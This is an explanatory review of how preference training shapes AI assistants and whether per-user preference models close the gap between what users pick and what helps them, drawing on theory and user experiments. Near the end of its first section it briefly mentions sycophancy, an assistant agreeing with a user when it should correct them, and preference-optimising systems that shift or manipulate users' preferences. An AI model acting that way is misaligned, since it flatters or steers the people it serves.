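# Can per-user preference models make AI assistants more helpful? Differences between users, and the gap between what people pick and what helps them

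## What preference training measures, and why it can miss what helps

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which learn from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. That training alone does not make a good assistant, because a likely continuation of a question can be another question or a confidently worded false statement. Developers therefore add further stages of training. In one of them, people choose which of several model outputs they prefer, and their choices guide the rest of the training.

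People do not always choose the output that helps them most. One proposed explanation is that users differ, so an assistant trained on everyone's choices suits nobody particularly well. A per-user preference model, which scores outputs differently depending on who is asking, is meant to address this. Another possibility is that most people misjudge outputs in the same way. A model of each person's choices would then reproduce that mistake.

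### How choices become an assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training procedure became the standard one. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers to prompts (whatever a user types in), and the language model learned to imitate these answers. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model that gives a numerical score to an output for a given prompt.

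A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. If output A has the score s(A) and output B the score s(B), then

P(a rater picks A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so about 73% of raters should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training starts from the raters' actual choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the two scores end up about one point apart. A score therefore reflects how often people pick an output, and the formula doesn't take into account what happened after they picked it.

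In the last stage, the assistant generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from each score that grows as the assistant moves away from its starting version, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text similar to what the raters saw. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

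*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, developers can train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the assistant currently ranks the wrong way round.

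Both methods, in their standard form, produce a pooled model, which learns from everybody's choices together with no record of who made them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the Bradley-Terry formula treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods also treat preferences as static, and calls the problem widely recognised. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a varied task. A pooled model can represent the remaining disagreement only as a smaller difference between two scores. A 60–40 split gives a difference of 0.41 whether 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or everyone slightly prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time.

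### What the word "preference" covers

Hausman (2012) observes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that we ordinarily find out people's preferences by asking which option they would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. Those questions can have different answers. For AI assistants, it helps to distinguish tastes, forecasts and wishes about one's own future behaviour, because they go wrong in different ways.

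A taste is a liking for the output itself, such as a liking for short paragraphs or a dry tone. Users are the authority on their own tastes. If one reader likes bullet points and another hates them, neither is wrong, and an assistant that gives both the same format annoys one of them for no reason. Per-user models are easiest to defend when they are used to match tastes.

A forecast is a guess about consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference depends on whether she wants to generate warmth, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Many requests to assistants are similar. A user picks one set of instructions over another because they expect it to get the job done, and they can be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's contractors to make this kind of guess on other people's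 behalf, by inferring what the writer of each prompt had wanted. They acknowledged that the inference might be wrong, since the contractors were not the users.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the third sense, the wish about one's own behaviour, with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips while hoping that the host will take the bowl away. In their mathematical model of online platforms, an impulsive part of the user reacts to the next item and a forward-looking part decides whether the visit was worth it. Even a platform run only for the user's good can then, if it sees only behaviour, raise the time people spend on it while leaving them worse off. They also note that some people have the same problem with nuts and others do not. On that account, a per-user model trained only on behaviour would offer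 each person their own particular temptation.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommendation systems cannot infer wishes of this kind from behavioural data and can hardly avoid asking people directly. But people do not always know what influences their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important influence on their preferences for AI help with writing, although it had almost no correlation with their choices. They ranked the effort a text required slightly lower, although its correlation was about 0.6. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of preference, from short-term wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values, and these can conflict at the same moment. A user's choice between two outputs does not show which of these layers it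 reflects.

People's feedback sometimes expresses no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where the same person had rated near-identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" with a stock greeting in reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. Scores on a scale may well vary more than choices between two outputs, and the researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences in many comparisons where one output is clearly better.

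Their point about wording is harder to dismiss, because "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could answer consistently, yet they would seem to have different preferences when they had in fact answered different questions. A clearer question would fix this, while training a separate model for each rater would preserve the confusion.

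### Helpfulness as a matter of results

Helpfulness is how much an output improves the result the user is after, so measuring it requires someone to use the output. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people follow step-by-step plans from language models. They counted a plan as helpful if it let people solve a problem accurately and quickly. They recorded whether each person got the answer right on the first try and how many seconds it took, then corrected statistically for differences in skill.

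Ouyang and colleagues similarly wrote that a helpful model should help users solve their task, but their main measure was which outputs their contractors preferred. The difference between that definition and that measure is the preference-helpfulness gap, the extent to which preferred outputs are not the ones that help most. At one stage they also had contractors judge whether an output was potentially harmful, but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. Judging helpfulness by reading an output requires much the same speculation.

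Results are easier to define for a maths problem than for a short story. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data. For many of these prompts, the result a user wants may be a text they like, in which case what they pick is also what helps them. Balepur and colleagues also warn that training on results alone could become paternalistic. The gap between what users pick and what helps them matters most when an output can look good without helping the user, such as a program that doesn't run.

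### Two explanations of the gap

Suppose an assistant can offer one of two plans, A or B, for the same task.

In the first case, users differ in what helps them. For 60% of users, plan A leads to success 90% of the time and plan B only 50% of the time; for the other 40%, the rates are reversed. Every user picks the plan that is better for them. A pooled model ranks A above B because 60% of users pick it, so everyone is given A and 74% succeed (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%). If an assistant gave each user their own pick, 90% would succeed. The 16-point shortfall comes entirely from user variance, meaning stable differences between people, so a perfect per-user model removes it.

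In the second case, plan B gives everyone a 90% chance of success and plan A gives everyone 50%, but A looks better in writing and 80% of users pick it. This is shared misjudgement, an error about what helps that most users make in the same direction. The pooled model gives everyone A, and half of them succeed. Giving each user the plan they pick raises the success rate to 58% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). Giving everyone B, even though most pick A, raises it to 90%.

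| | A for everyone | B for everyone | Each user's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: user variance in what helps | 74% | 66% | 90% |
| Case 2: shared misjudgement | 50% | 90% | 58% |

Users also disagree in the second case, where one in five picks B. So finding that people choose differently does not establish that different things help them. A per-user model outperforming the pooled one does not establish this either. In the second case, the per-user model gains eight points over the pooled model but misses another 32 that it could have gained.

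Predicting people's picks more accurately also raises success in the first case but lowers it in the second. In the first, a per-user model that predicts the pick correctly 60% of the time does no better than the pooled model. At 70% accuracy it reaches 78% success, and every further gain in accuracy helps. In the second, choosing between the plans by coin toss would give 70% success, compared with 58% from predicting every pick perfectly.

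A record of choices cannot distinguish the two cases. If 60% of users picked A in the second case instead of 80%, the choices would look exactly like those in the first, with the same score difference of 0.41. Recording who made each choice would not help, because users who are right about what helps them and users misled by appearances produce the same record. To tell them apart, someone has to observe what happens when people use the plans. Real tasks presumably mix the two cases, and the remedy is useful only to the extent that the first case applies.

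### Four premises of the remedy

Per-user preference models close the gap only to the extent that four things hold.

1. Users differ in what helps them. Records of how different people fare with the same outputs bear on this directly, while surveys and preference datasets show only that people choose differently.
2. Each user picks what helps them. The telling experiments record a user's pick, assign one of the outputs at random, and compare the results of those who got their pick with the results of those who did not.
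3. A model can learn those picks from the data available. The evidence here is held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in training that a model predicts correctly, and in particular how much it rises when the model has information about the user.
4. Following the picks does the user good. This calls for trials with the people whose choices the models learned, and for studies of how assistants behave once they hold a profile or memory of a user.

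The fourth premise does not follow from the second. A pick can be right for today's task even if many such picks leave the person worse off over time, as with the chips. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out that reward models typically learn how good an output is as an answer to a particular request, which is narrower than what is good for the user as a whole. They add that a system that optimises for a person's current preferences risks shifting or manipulating those preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, so the picks a model learns from may partly result from what it served before. A user who enjoys agreement may also reward an assistant for agreeing when it should have corrected them, a failing that researchers call sycophancy, and a model of that user's choices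 would count each such reply as a success.

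## Theory: what pooling users loses and what a per-user model can recover

A pooled model turns everyone's choices into one ranking of outputs. If users want different things, no single ranking suits them all, and training has to weigh some people's choices against others' using a rule that developers rarely choose on purpose.

### Pooled training as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that rule is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the person is. If each person picks the output they value more, the share of the data in which output a beats output b, written p(a, b), is the share of people who value a more. Averaging these shares over all the outputs that a could face gives

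BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all outputs b

This is the Borda count, which matches a voting rule that gives candidates more points the higher each voter ranks them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks outputs exactly by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs that all appear equally often, and a reward model that can give any output any score.

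A vote of this kind leaves out how much each person has at stake. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from output A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain nothing from A and 10 units from B. If everyone picks the output that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the pooled model serves A to everyone and the average benefit is 0.6. A per-user model would serve each user their own pick, which raises the average to 4.6 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10) and recovers the whole loss of 4 units. But a developer who can measure the stakes could recover 3.4 of those units without personalisation, by serving B to everyone for an average of 4.

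Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

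With three or more outputs, the pooled model's ranking of any two also depends on which others the raters saw. Say 60% of users rank A first, B second and C third, and 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival, for an average of 0.6. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 0.7. Adding C therefore makes the pooled model rank B first, although 60% of users prefer A to B with or without C.

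Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling does rank outputs by their average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. Pooling can fail when some outputs divide people much more than others do, as B does in the 60–40 example. They also prove that, in the general case, no algorithm can reliably recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, however many it has.

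Their method, distributional preference learning, at least detects the problem by giving each output a range of scores instead of one. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness judgements alone, 77% after training on harmlessness alone, and 53% after training on both. The range shows that judgements differ, but the cause could be different needs or different mistakes.

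### How much pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss as distortion, which is the best average benefit any single assistant could provide divided by the average benefit the trained assistant provides. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the 60–40 example, distortion is 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7.

Their users choose with some randomness. Each has a value between 0 and 1 for every output and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values multiplied by a number β. When β is large, even small differences in value reliably decide the choice. If each user contributes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

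(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.1 for β = 4 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof constructs a population in which a small minority gets full value from one special output and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a little value from every output except the special one. With the right group sizes, users split 50–50 on every pair of outputs. The special output has the highest average value, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others.

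Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β if training must also keep the assistant close to its starting version. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix beats on average, and its guarantee matches the limit in the formula.

All these figures describe populations designed to make the method fail, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also constructs such a case, with a majority and a minority for whom pooled training gets the direction of the average preference wrong and the population's loss can be arbitrarily large. A result by Shirali and colleagues, summarised in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), is more informative about ordinary cases. It shows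 that pooled training departs from the average of individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences are spread.

An assistant that knows something about its users can do better than the best assistant that treats them all the same. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example with two equally common types of user, where one type values only output A and the other values only output B. Any single policy gets half the possible value, while matching outputs to types gets all of it. The paper also proves that knowing facts about users doesn't change the worst-case limit if those facts are unrelated to their preferences. If the members of a group share a favourite output, the paper's group-aware method comes close to the best result for that group.

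Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The method used one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, its distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for pooled Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the group-aware method did only slightly better than chance for that group, while the pooled method did worse, having helped the population as a whole at the expense of some groups. The researchers had also picked the groups after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, which makes a benefit from grouping more likely.

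### When choices reveal each user's scores

Many choices from one person contain more information than one choice each from many people. Gölz and colleagues point out that the randomness in a person's choices helps show how strong their preferences are, because someone who picks A over B 95% of the time has a stronger preference than someone who picks it 55% of the time. With enough repetitions, the Bradley-Terry formula recovers a person's values up to a constant. Comparing strengths between people also requires assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, because otherwise a careful chooser could be mistaken for someone who cares more.

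Real users make too few choices for this, so per-user models borrow from other users. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies when the borrowing works. In Kang's model, user i's score for output a in reply to prompt x is

R_i(x, a) = λ_i · φ(x, a)

Here φ(x, a) is a list of features that the model uses for all users. Length and technical depth are intuitive examples, though learned features rarely have such clear names. The list λ_i contains user i's weights for how much each feature matters to them. The learner must infer both lists from users' choices.

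Kang assumes a fixed set of users who choose by the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to longer lists of options. The true features and weights must lie within the bounded family of models that the learner searches, and each user's best output must beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The theorem also requires users diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in the features that could change which output comes first. A simple learner that keeps refitting its model and favours the highest-scoring output for each user then loses only a finite total amount of reward, however long it runs. Without that diversity, the worst-case loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

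If nobody's choices depend on technical depth, a model can't learn which outputs are technical from any number of those choices. When users are too alike, the model learns only the features they all care about. That may do little harm while the users stay the same, but it leaves the model unprepared for a new user who cares about other features.

The theorem's claim that diverse users are necessary for learning is less convincing than its claim that they are sufficient. The proof of necessity relies on two candidate models that give almost the same scores but recommend different outputs. This seems to conflict with the assumption that each user's favourite output wins by a fixed margin, because two sets of scores that differ everywhere by less than half that margin must put the same output first. Kang's result for a fixed dataset also uses only the boundedness and margin assumptions, although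 the paper's abstract ties it to diversity. It is safer to conclude that diverse users are sufficient for learning, given the other assumptions.

The amount of data needed is a more practical obstacle. Kang simulated ten users designed to fit the model. Mistakes became rare early on, but even in the quickest of three runs, the last mistake came at round 102,781, after more than 10,000 choices per user.

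A model could also infer a newcomer's weights from a few of their choices, without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, mispredicts some users when it infers their preferences from choices, even with unlimited examples. How often people pick an option follows a curve as their preference for it gets stronger, and this network can only apply a straight-line correction. Sun and colleagues call adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible, but their theorem doesn't show that, and ordinary estimation can recover a person's scores from enough choices. They propose also recording response times, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. This helps measure how strongly someone prefers an output, but a strong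 preference can still be mistaken.

### What a perfect per-user model would still get wrong

The results on learning individual users concern the score behind a user's choices. If users misjudge outputs, that score differs from how much the outputs help them. This reference's own derivation, below, separates the two.

Let c_i be user i's choice score for output A over output B, positive if the user leans towards A. It has three parts:

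c_i = b_i + m + e_i

The term b_i is how much more A would really help this user than B would. The term m is the misjudgement that is the same for everyone, and e_i is the user's personal misjudgement, which averages zero across users because any common part belongs in m. We assume that b_i and e_i are independent, and write V_b and V_e for their variances across users.

An ideal pooled model learns the average choice score, which is the average benefit plus m. (This assumption favours pooling, since actual pooled training gives a Borda ranking.) Averaging cancels out personal misjudgements, but also the differences in benefit between users. The model's average squared error against each user's real benefit is m² + V_b.

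An ideal per-user model learns c_i itself, which combines the differences in benefit with the personal misjudgements. Its average squared error is m² + V_e.

Switching from the pooled model to the per-user model therefore reduces squared error only if V_b is larger than V_e, that is, if benefit varies across users more than personal misjudgement does. The term m² appears in both errors, so neither model removes any of the shared misjudgement. With m = 3, the errors are:

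| | Pooled model | Per-user model | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit varies more (V_b = 4, V_e = 1) | 13 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Misjudgement varies more (V_b = 1, V_e = 4) | 10 | 13 | 9.8 |

The last column is for a model that starts from the average score and moves part of the way towards each user's own score. The best fraction to move is V_b / (V_b + V_e), which is 80% in the first row and 20% in the second. Some personalisation therefore helps whenever benefit varies at all, but a developer must know both variances to choose the right amount. Even the best fraction leaves the 9 units of error that come from m.

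A per-user model trained on few choices also has estimation error, which adds to V_e and raises the threshold further. More choices from the same person reduce this error and the effect of mistakes that vary from one choice to the next, but they don't correct a consistent bias, such as always trusting the longer answer.

Personalisation can still do some good when V_b is zero, however, because squared error is not the same as success. In the earlier example of shared misjudgement, benefit did not vary, but giving users their own picks raised success because a personal quirk outweighed the shared mistake for one user in five.

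### Why choices cannot separate benefit from misjudgement

The two populations in the table need opposite policies but can produce the same data. In both, the choice scores have a variance of 5. If the average benefit is also the same, and benefit and misjudgement both follow bell curves, the two populations have identical distributions of choice scores. Adding any amount to a user's benefit and subtracting the same amount from their misjudgement leaves every choice probability unchanged. Collecting more choices therefore gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the two, but doesn't show how much of it is benefit and how much is misjudgement.

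Choices also don't show whether either output helped. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data identify only differences between rewards, so a choice between two good answers can look the same in the data as a choice between two useless ones.

The mathematics of hidden context also doesn't distinguish errors in judgement from differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent an irrational judgement as a true value plus a random disturbance, and they put the disturbance in the same place in their formula as a rater's identity. But the two can look the same in behaviour. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues' reluctant party guest empties the bowl of chips, just as a guest who is glad of every chip does. If the empty bowl is the only evidence, a platform has no grounds for treating the two guests differently.

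Telling whether a choice reflects a benefit to the user or a misjudgement requires either evidence beyond the choices, such as whether the user's program ran, or an assumption about how people err. The simplest assumption is that they don't err, and a defender of per-user models can make a good case for it in matters of taste. Overruling a user's choice there would require better evidence of what the user likes than the user has, and it is hard to say what that evidence could be. In the coffee ratings, for example, no test of a coffee would be better evidence than the drinker's opinion.

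This reply is strongest when people choose after they have experienced the output. Someone who picks a tone from a single sample is partly predicting whether they will still like it after fifty responses, and they can be wrong. The reply also applies to only part of most requests. A student's preference for a friendly explanation of fractions is good evidence about which tone to use, but much weaker evidence about which explanation will let them solve the next problem.

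## Experiments: do users do better with the outputs they pick?

A person who picks one set of instructions and follows it learns whether it worked, but not whether the other set would have worked better. Researchers can compare the two by assigning the instructions at random, regardless of which set people picked.

Balepur and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with the 126 people who tried out their step-by-step plans. They called their web interface Planorama.

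### How Planorama worked

The researchers collected 150 maths word problems and 150 multi-step trivia questions, keeping only questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. For each question, one of four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B or Llama 3 405B) wrote two plans that differed in detail, number of steps or strategy and didn't give away the answer.

For each question, a user went through four steps:

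1. They read the question and both plans, and picked the plan they expected to help them answer more accurately or quickly. They could also call it a tie.
2. The interface gave them one of the two plans at random, whatever they had picked.
3. They followed the plan one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia.
4. They submitted answers until one was right or 180 seconds had passed.

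About a third of the users didn't compare the plans before following them. They performed much like the others, so comparing the plans first doesn't seem to have affected the results. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. Each plan therefore had its own group of users. Plans averaged fewer than ten attempts each, so there was a serious risk that a plan would look good merely because skilled people happened to get it.

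Balepur and colleagues dealt with it through item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items at the same time. In its usual form, the chance that a user answers correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of answering the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar formula predicts how long a user takes when they answer correctly. The method fits the values to all the attempts together, so a user who succeeds where most people fail gets a high skill estimate, and their success counts less in the plan's favour.

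Suppose γ is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 0, and plan B is easier, with a difficulty of −1. Both plans are for the same question, so the difference in difficulty comes from the plans. If plan A goes to users with a skill of 1, 73% of them succeed. If plan B goes to users with a skill of −1, only 50% succeed. Plan A then has the higher success rate, even though a user with a skill of 0 would succeed 50% of the time with A and 73% with B.

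The researchers reached the same conclusions when they compared plans by accuracy alone, by time alone and by simple averages. But all these measures show only which plan works better for users in general. The formula gives two users with the same skill the same chance of success with a given plan, so it cannot represent a plan that suits one of them and not the other.

### What most users picked

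The plan that most users picked was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Balepur and colleagues also tried several substitutes for users' picks, including six reward models and a GPT-4o agent that carried out the plans itself with the same kinds of tools.

| Way of choosing between the plans | Matches the more helpful plan, maths | Matches the more helpful plan, trivia |
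|---|---|---|
| Majority of users' picks | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgement of what would help users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Results of the GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models' scores (lowest to highest) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

None of the six reward models reached 63%. In trivia, all six matched users' picks more often than they matched the more helpful plan, as one would expect from models trained on choices. In maths, only two did.

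With 150 questions of each type, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so users' picks might have been no better than guesses or might have contained some real information. The labels for which plan was more helpful are also sometimes wrong. If 70% of people would succeed with one plan and 50% with the other, and nine people try each, the better plan comes out ahead only about 80% of the time. At that error rate, the average match of 54% would mean that users picked the better plan about 57% of the time, so their picks would still be a weak guide to what helps.

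### Each user's pick and each user's results

Even if the majority is wrong about which plan is better on average, each person could still be right about which plan is better for them. To test this, Balepur and colleagues compared accuracy and speed between attempts where users had received the plan they picked and attempts where they had received the plan they rejected. Because users received plans at random, neither group of attempts should have had easier questions or more skilled users.

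The researchers rarely found a difference. They concluded that individual variation does not explain the gap between what people prefer and what helps them.

In the invented user-variance case from the start of this reference, users succeeded 90% of the time with the plans they picked and 50% with those they rejected. In the shared-misjudgement case, the rates were 58% and 82%. Planorama's results fall between these two cases, and users' picks seem to have had little to do with their success.

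This limits what a per-user model could achieve on these tasks. A model that predicted every pick correctly would give all users the plan they picked. A coin toss would give them that plan half the time, so the model's advantage over the coin is half the difference in success between picked and rejected plans. If that difference is close to zero, better predictions can barely improve users' success.

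### How far the result reaches

The researchers compared 95% confidence intervals, ranges that allow for chance variation. Overlapping intervals do not prove there is no effect. Suppose users succeeded 70% of the time with picked plans and 64% with rejected ones, each with a margin of error of four points. The intervals would overlap, but the six-point difference would still be statistically significant, because its margin of error is about 5.7 points. Giving users the plans they pick, rather than choosing between the two at random, would then raise the success rate by three points, which a developer might well want.

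An average near zero could also hide some users who choose well. If one user in five gained 20 points from following their own picks and everyone else lost five, the average difference would be zero. Planorama recorded about 35 attempts per user, which is too few to identify these users. With 17 attempts in each condition and a success rate around 50%, luck alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more for roughly a third of users.

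The result may also have occurred because many pairs of plans were about equally good. Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair led to clearly better results than the worse one. But they sorted the plans by those same results, which would create some gap even if every difference were due to chance. Users also had little reason to choose carefully, because their pick did not affect which plan they got. The researchers removed seven people who failed attention checks, but such checks catch only the most careless users.

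The plans came from 2024 models, and newer models may make fewer or different mistakes. The tasks also had definite answers and a three-minute limit, so they reveal little about matters of taste.

The study did not train a per-user model. Its result is evidence against giving people the outputs they would pick, at least on tasks like these. It is much weaker evidence about a model that learns from each person's results, because people may differ in what helps them even if they can't tell what does.

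Research on "learning styles" shows how to test whether people need different outputs. The learning-styles idea is that some students learn best from pictures and others from words, so teachers should match lessons to students. A proper test sorts students by style, randomly assigns picture or word lessons within each group, and gives everyone the same exam. The idea passes only if picture lessons produce better scores in one group and word lessons produce better scores in the other. Showing that students prefer different formats isn't enough, nor is showing that students who like pictures do well with pictures, since they might do equally well with words. A 2008 review by the psychologist Harold Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the idea. To show that users need different outputs, an experiment on assistants would have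 to find that output A works better for one identifiable group and output B for another.

### What drove the picks in Planorama

Users tended to pick plans with fewer steps, and in trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. Balepur and colleagues tested five such surface features, including readability and variety of vocabulary. Together, the features explained about 12% of the variation in picks for maths and 14% for trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness for maths and about 5% for trivia, where shorter plans worked better. Users therefore shared some preferences that were mostly unrelated to helpfulness, though these explained only a small part of the variation in their picks.

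The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. In one, the question was how many three-point shots a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes four free throws and five two-point shots per game. The first plan subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots from the season total, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-point shots, and then divides by 15 games to get 3. The second plan divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 and 10, which leaves 9 points, or 3 three-point shots.

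Both plans are correct, and most users picked the first. But only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer, while everyone who followed the second did. The researchers suggest that users picked the more familiar method, since people often learn to add things up before dividing. The second plan also keeps the numbers small, which may make mistakes less likely.

Users could not have foreseen some of the problems with the plans they picked. One trivia question asked for the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, originated. Most users picked a plan that used a single web search, but when one person tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it succeeded.

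Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in which users or the GPT-4o agent used the least helpful plans. Most failed because the user or agent carried out a valid step badly, so checking the plan for errors beforehand would not have prevented those failures.

### Programmers and students

Programmers can run code soon after accepting it, so we might expect them to judge assistants better. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. Each of the others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window.

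Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those using the larger of two CodeLlama programming models took 64 seconds less, while those using the smaller one took 10 seconds more. But programmers accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggestions as they typed, compared with 9% of the smaller model's, and rated the larger model less helpful (3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2). They complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat version was slow to respond.

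Each version of each model had only about 25 to 35 users, so some of these differences, including the gap between 5% and 9%, could be due to chance. The speed difference is clearer for the chat versions, where users of the larger model finished tasks about 23% faster than users of the smaller one. Programmers rated GPT-4o the most helpful chat model, but its users were not significantly faster than users of the older GPT-3.5.

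No programmer tried more than one model, so the study cannot show whether individuals would have picked the one that made them faster. It does show that a group's acceptance rate can be a poor guide to the group's speed. How often programmers kept the suggestions they accepted was a better guide. Mozannar and colleagues checked accepted suggestions up to a minute later and found that those from the larger CodeLlama were more likely to still be in the program than those from the smaller one.

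*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), a study of memory aids, comes closer to testing individuals. In it, 45 students used a flashcard app to learn difficult English words for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Each aid linked a word to a simpler one that sounds similar. For example, one linked "benevolent" to "benefit", with the explanation that a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Students who got a word wrong saw one of two aids for it and rated the aid from 1 to 5. The app then kept showing them the word until they got it right.

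Students' ratings of the aids were almost unrelated to how many attempts those same students needed to get the right answer (correlation −0.06). If students could tell which aids work for them, they should need fewer attempts with the aids they rate highly. Some words are harder than others whatever the aid, which may have weakened the correlation even if students judged the aids well. Also, no student learned the same word with both aids, and the number of attempts measures only short-term learning.

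The researchers also compared the two aids for each word across students. The aid with the higher average rating was faster to learn from in 50.7% of 73 pairs. When students saw both aids side by side, the one most of them picked was faster to learn from in only 40.7% of 59 pairs. With so few pairs, the second figure could easily differ from 50% by chance. It also mixes different people, because the app asked for side-by-side picks from students who had just got the word right, whereas the learning speeds came from students who had got it wrong.

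### Ratings that follow expectations

People who use the same model can rate it differently because they expected different things. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models. The tasks were to recreate a picture, write a message for a sales job application and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, everyone read a page about either the model they would use or a stronger or weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for instance, might read that they had GPT-5.

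How the model was described affected people's ratings but not the quality of their work, which depended on the model they actually used. People who believed they had a stronger model started with higher opinions of its usefulness and intelligence, and the gap narrowed with use but did not close.

Morabito and colleagues then examined what correlated with changes in how useful and intelligent each person thought the model was, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. The quality of the person's work had a correlation of −0.01 with changes in perceived usefulness and 0.11 with changes in perceived intelligence, neither significantly different from zero. The correlations were higher for whether the model had met the person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and for how much confidence they had gained in working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

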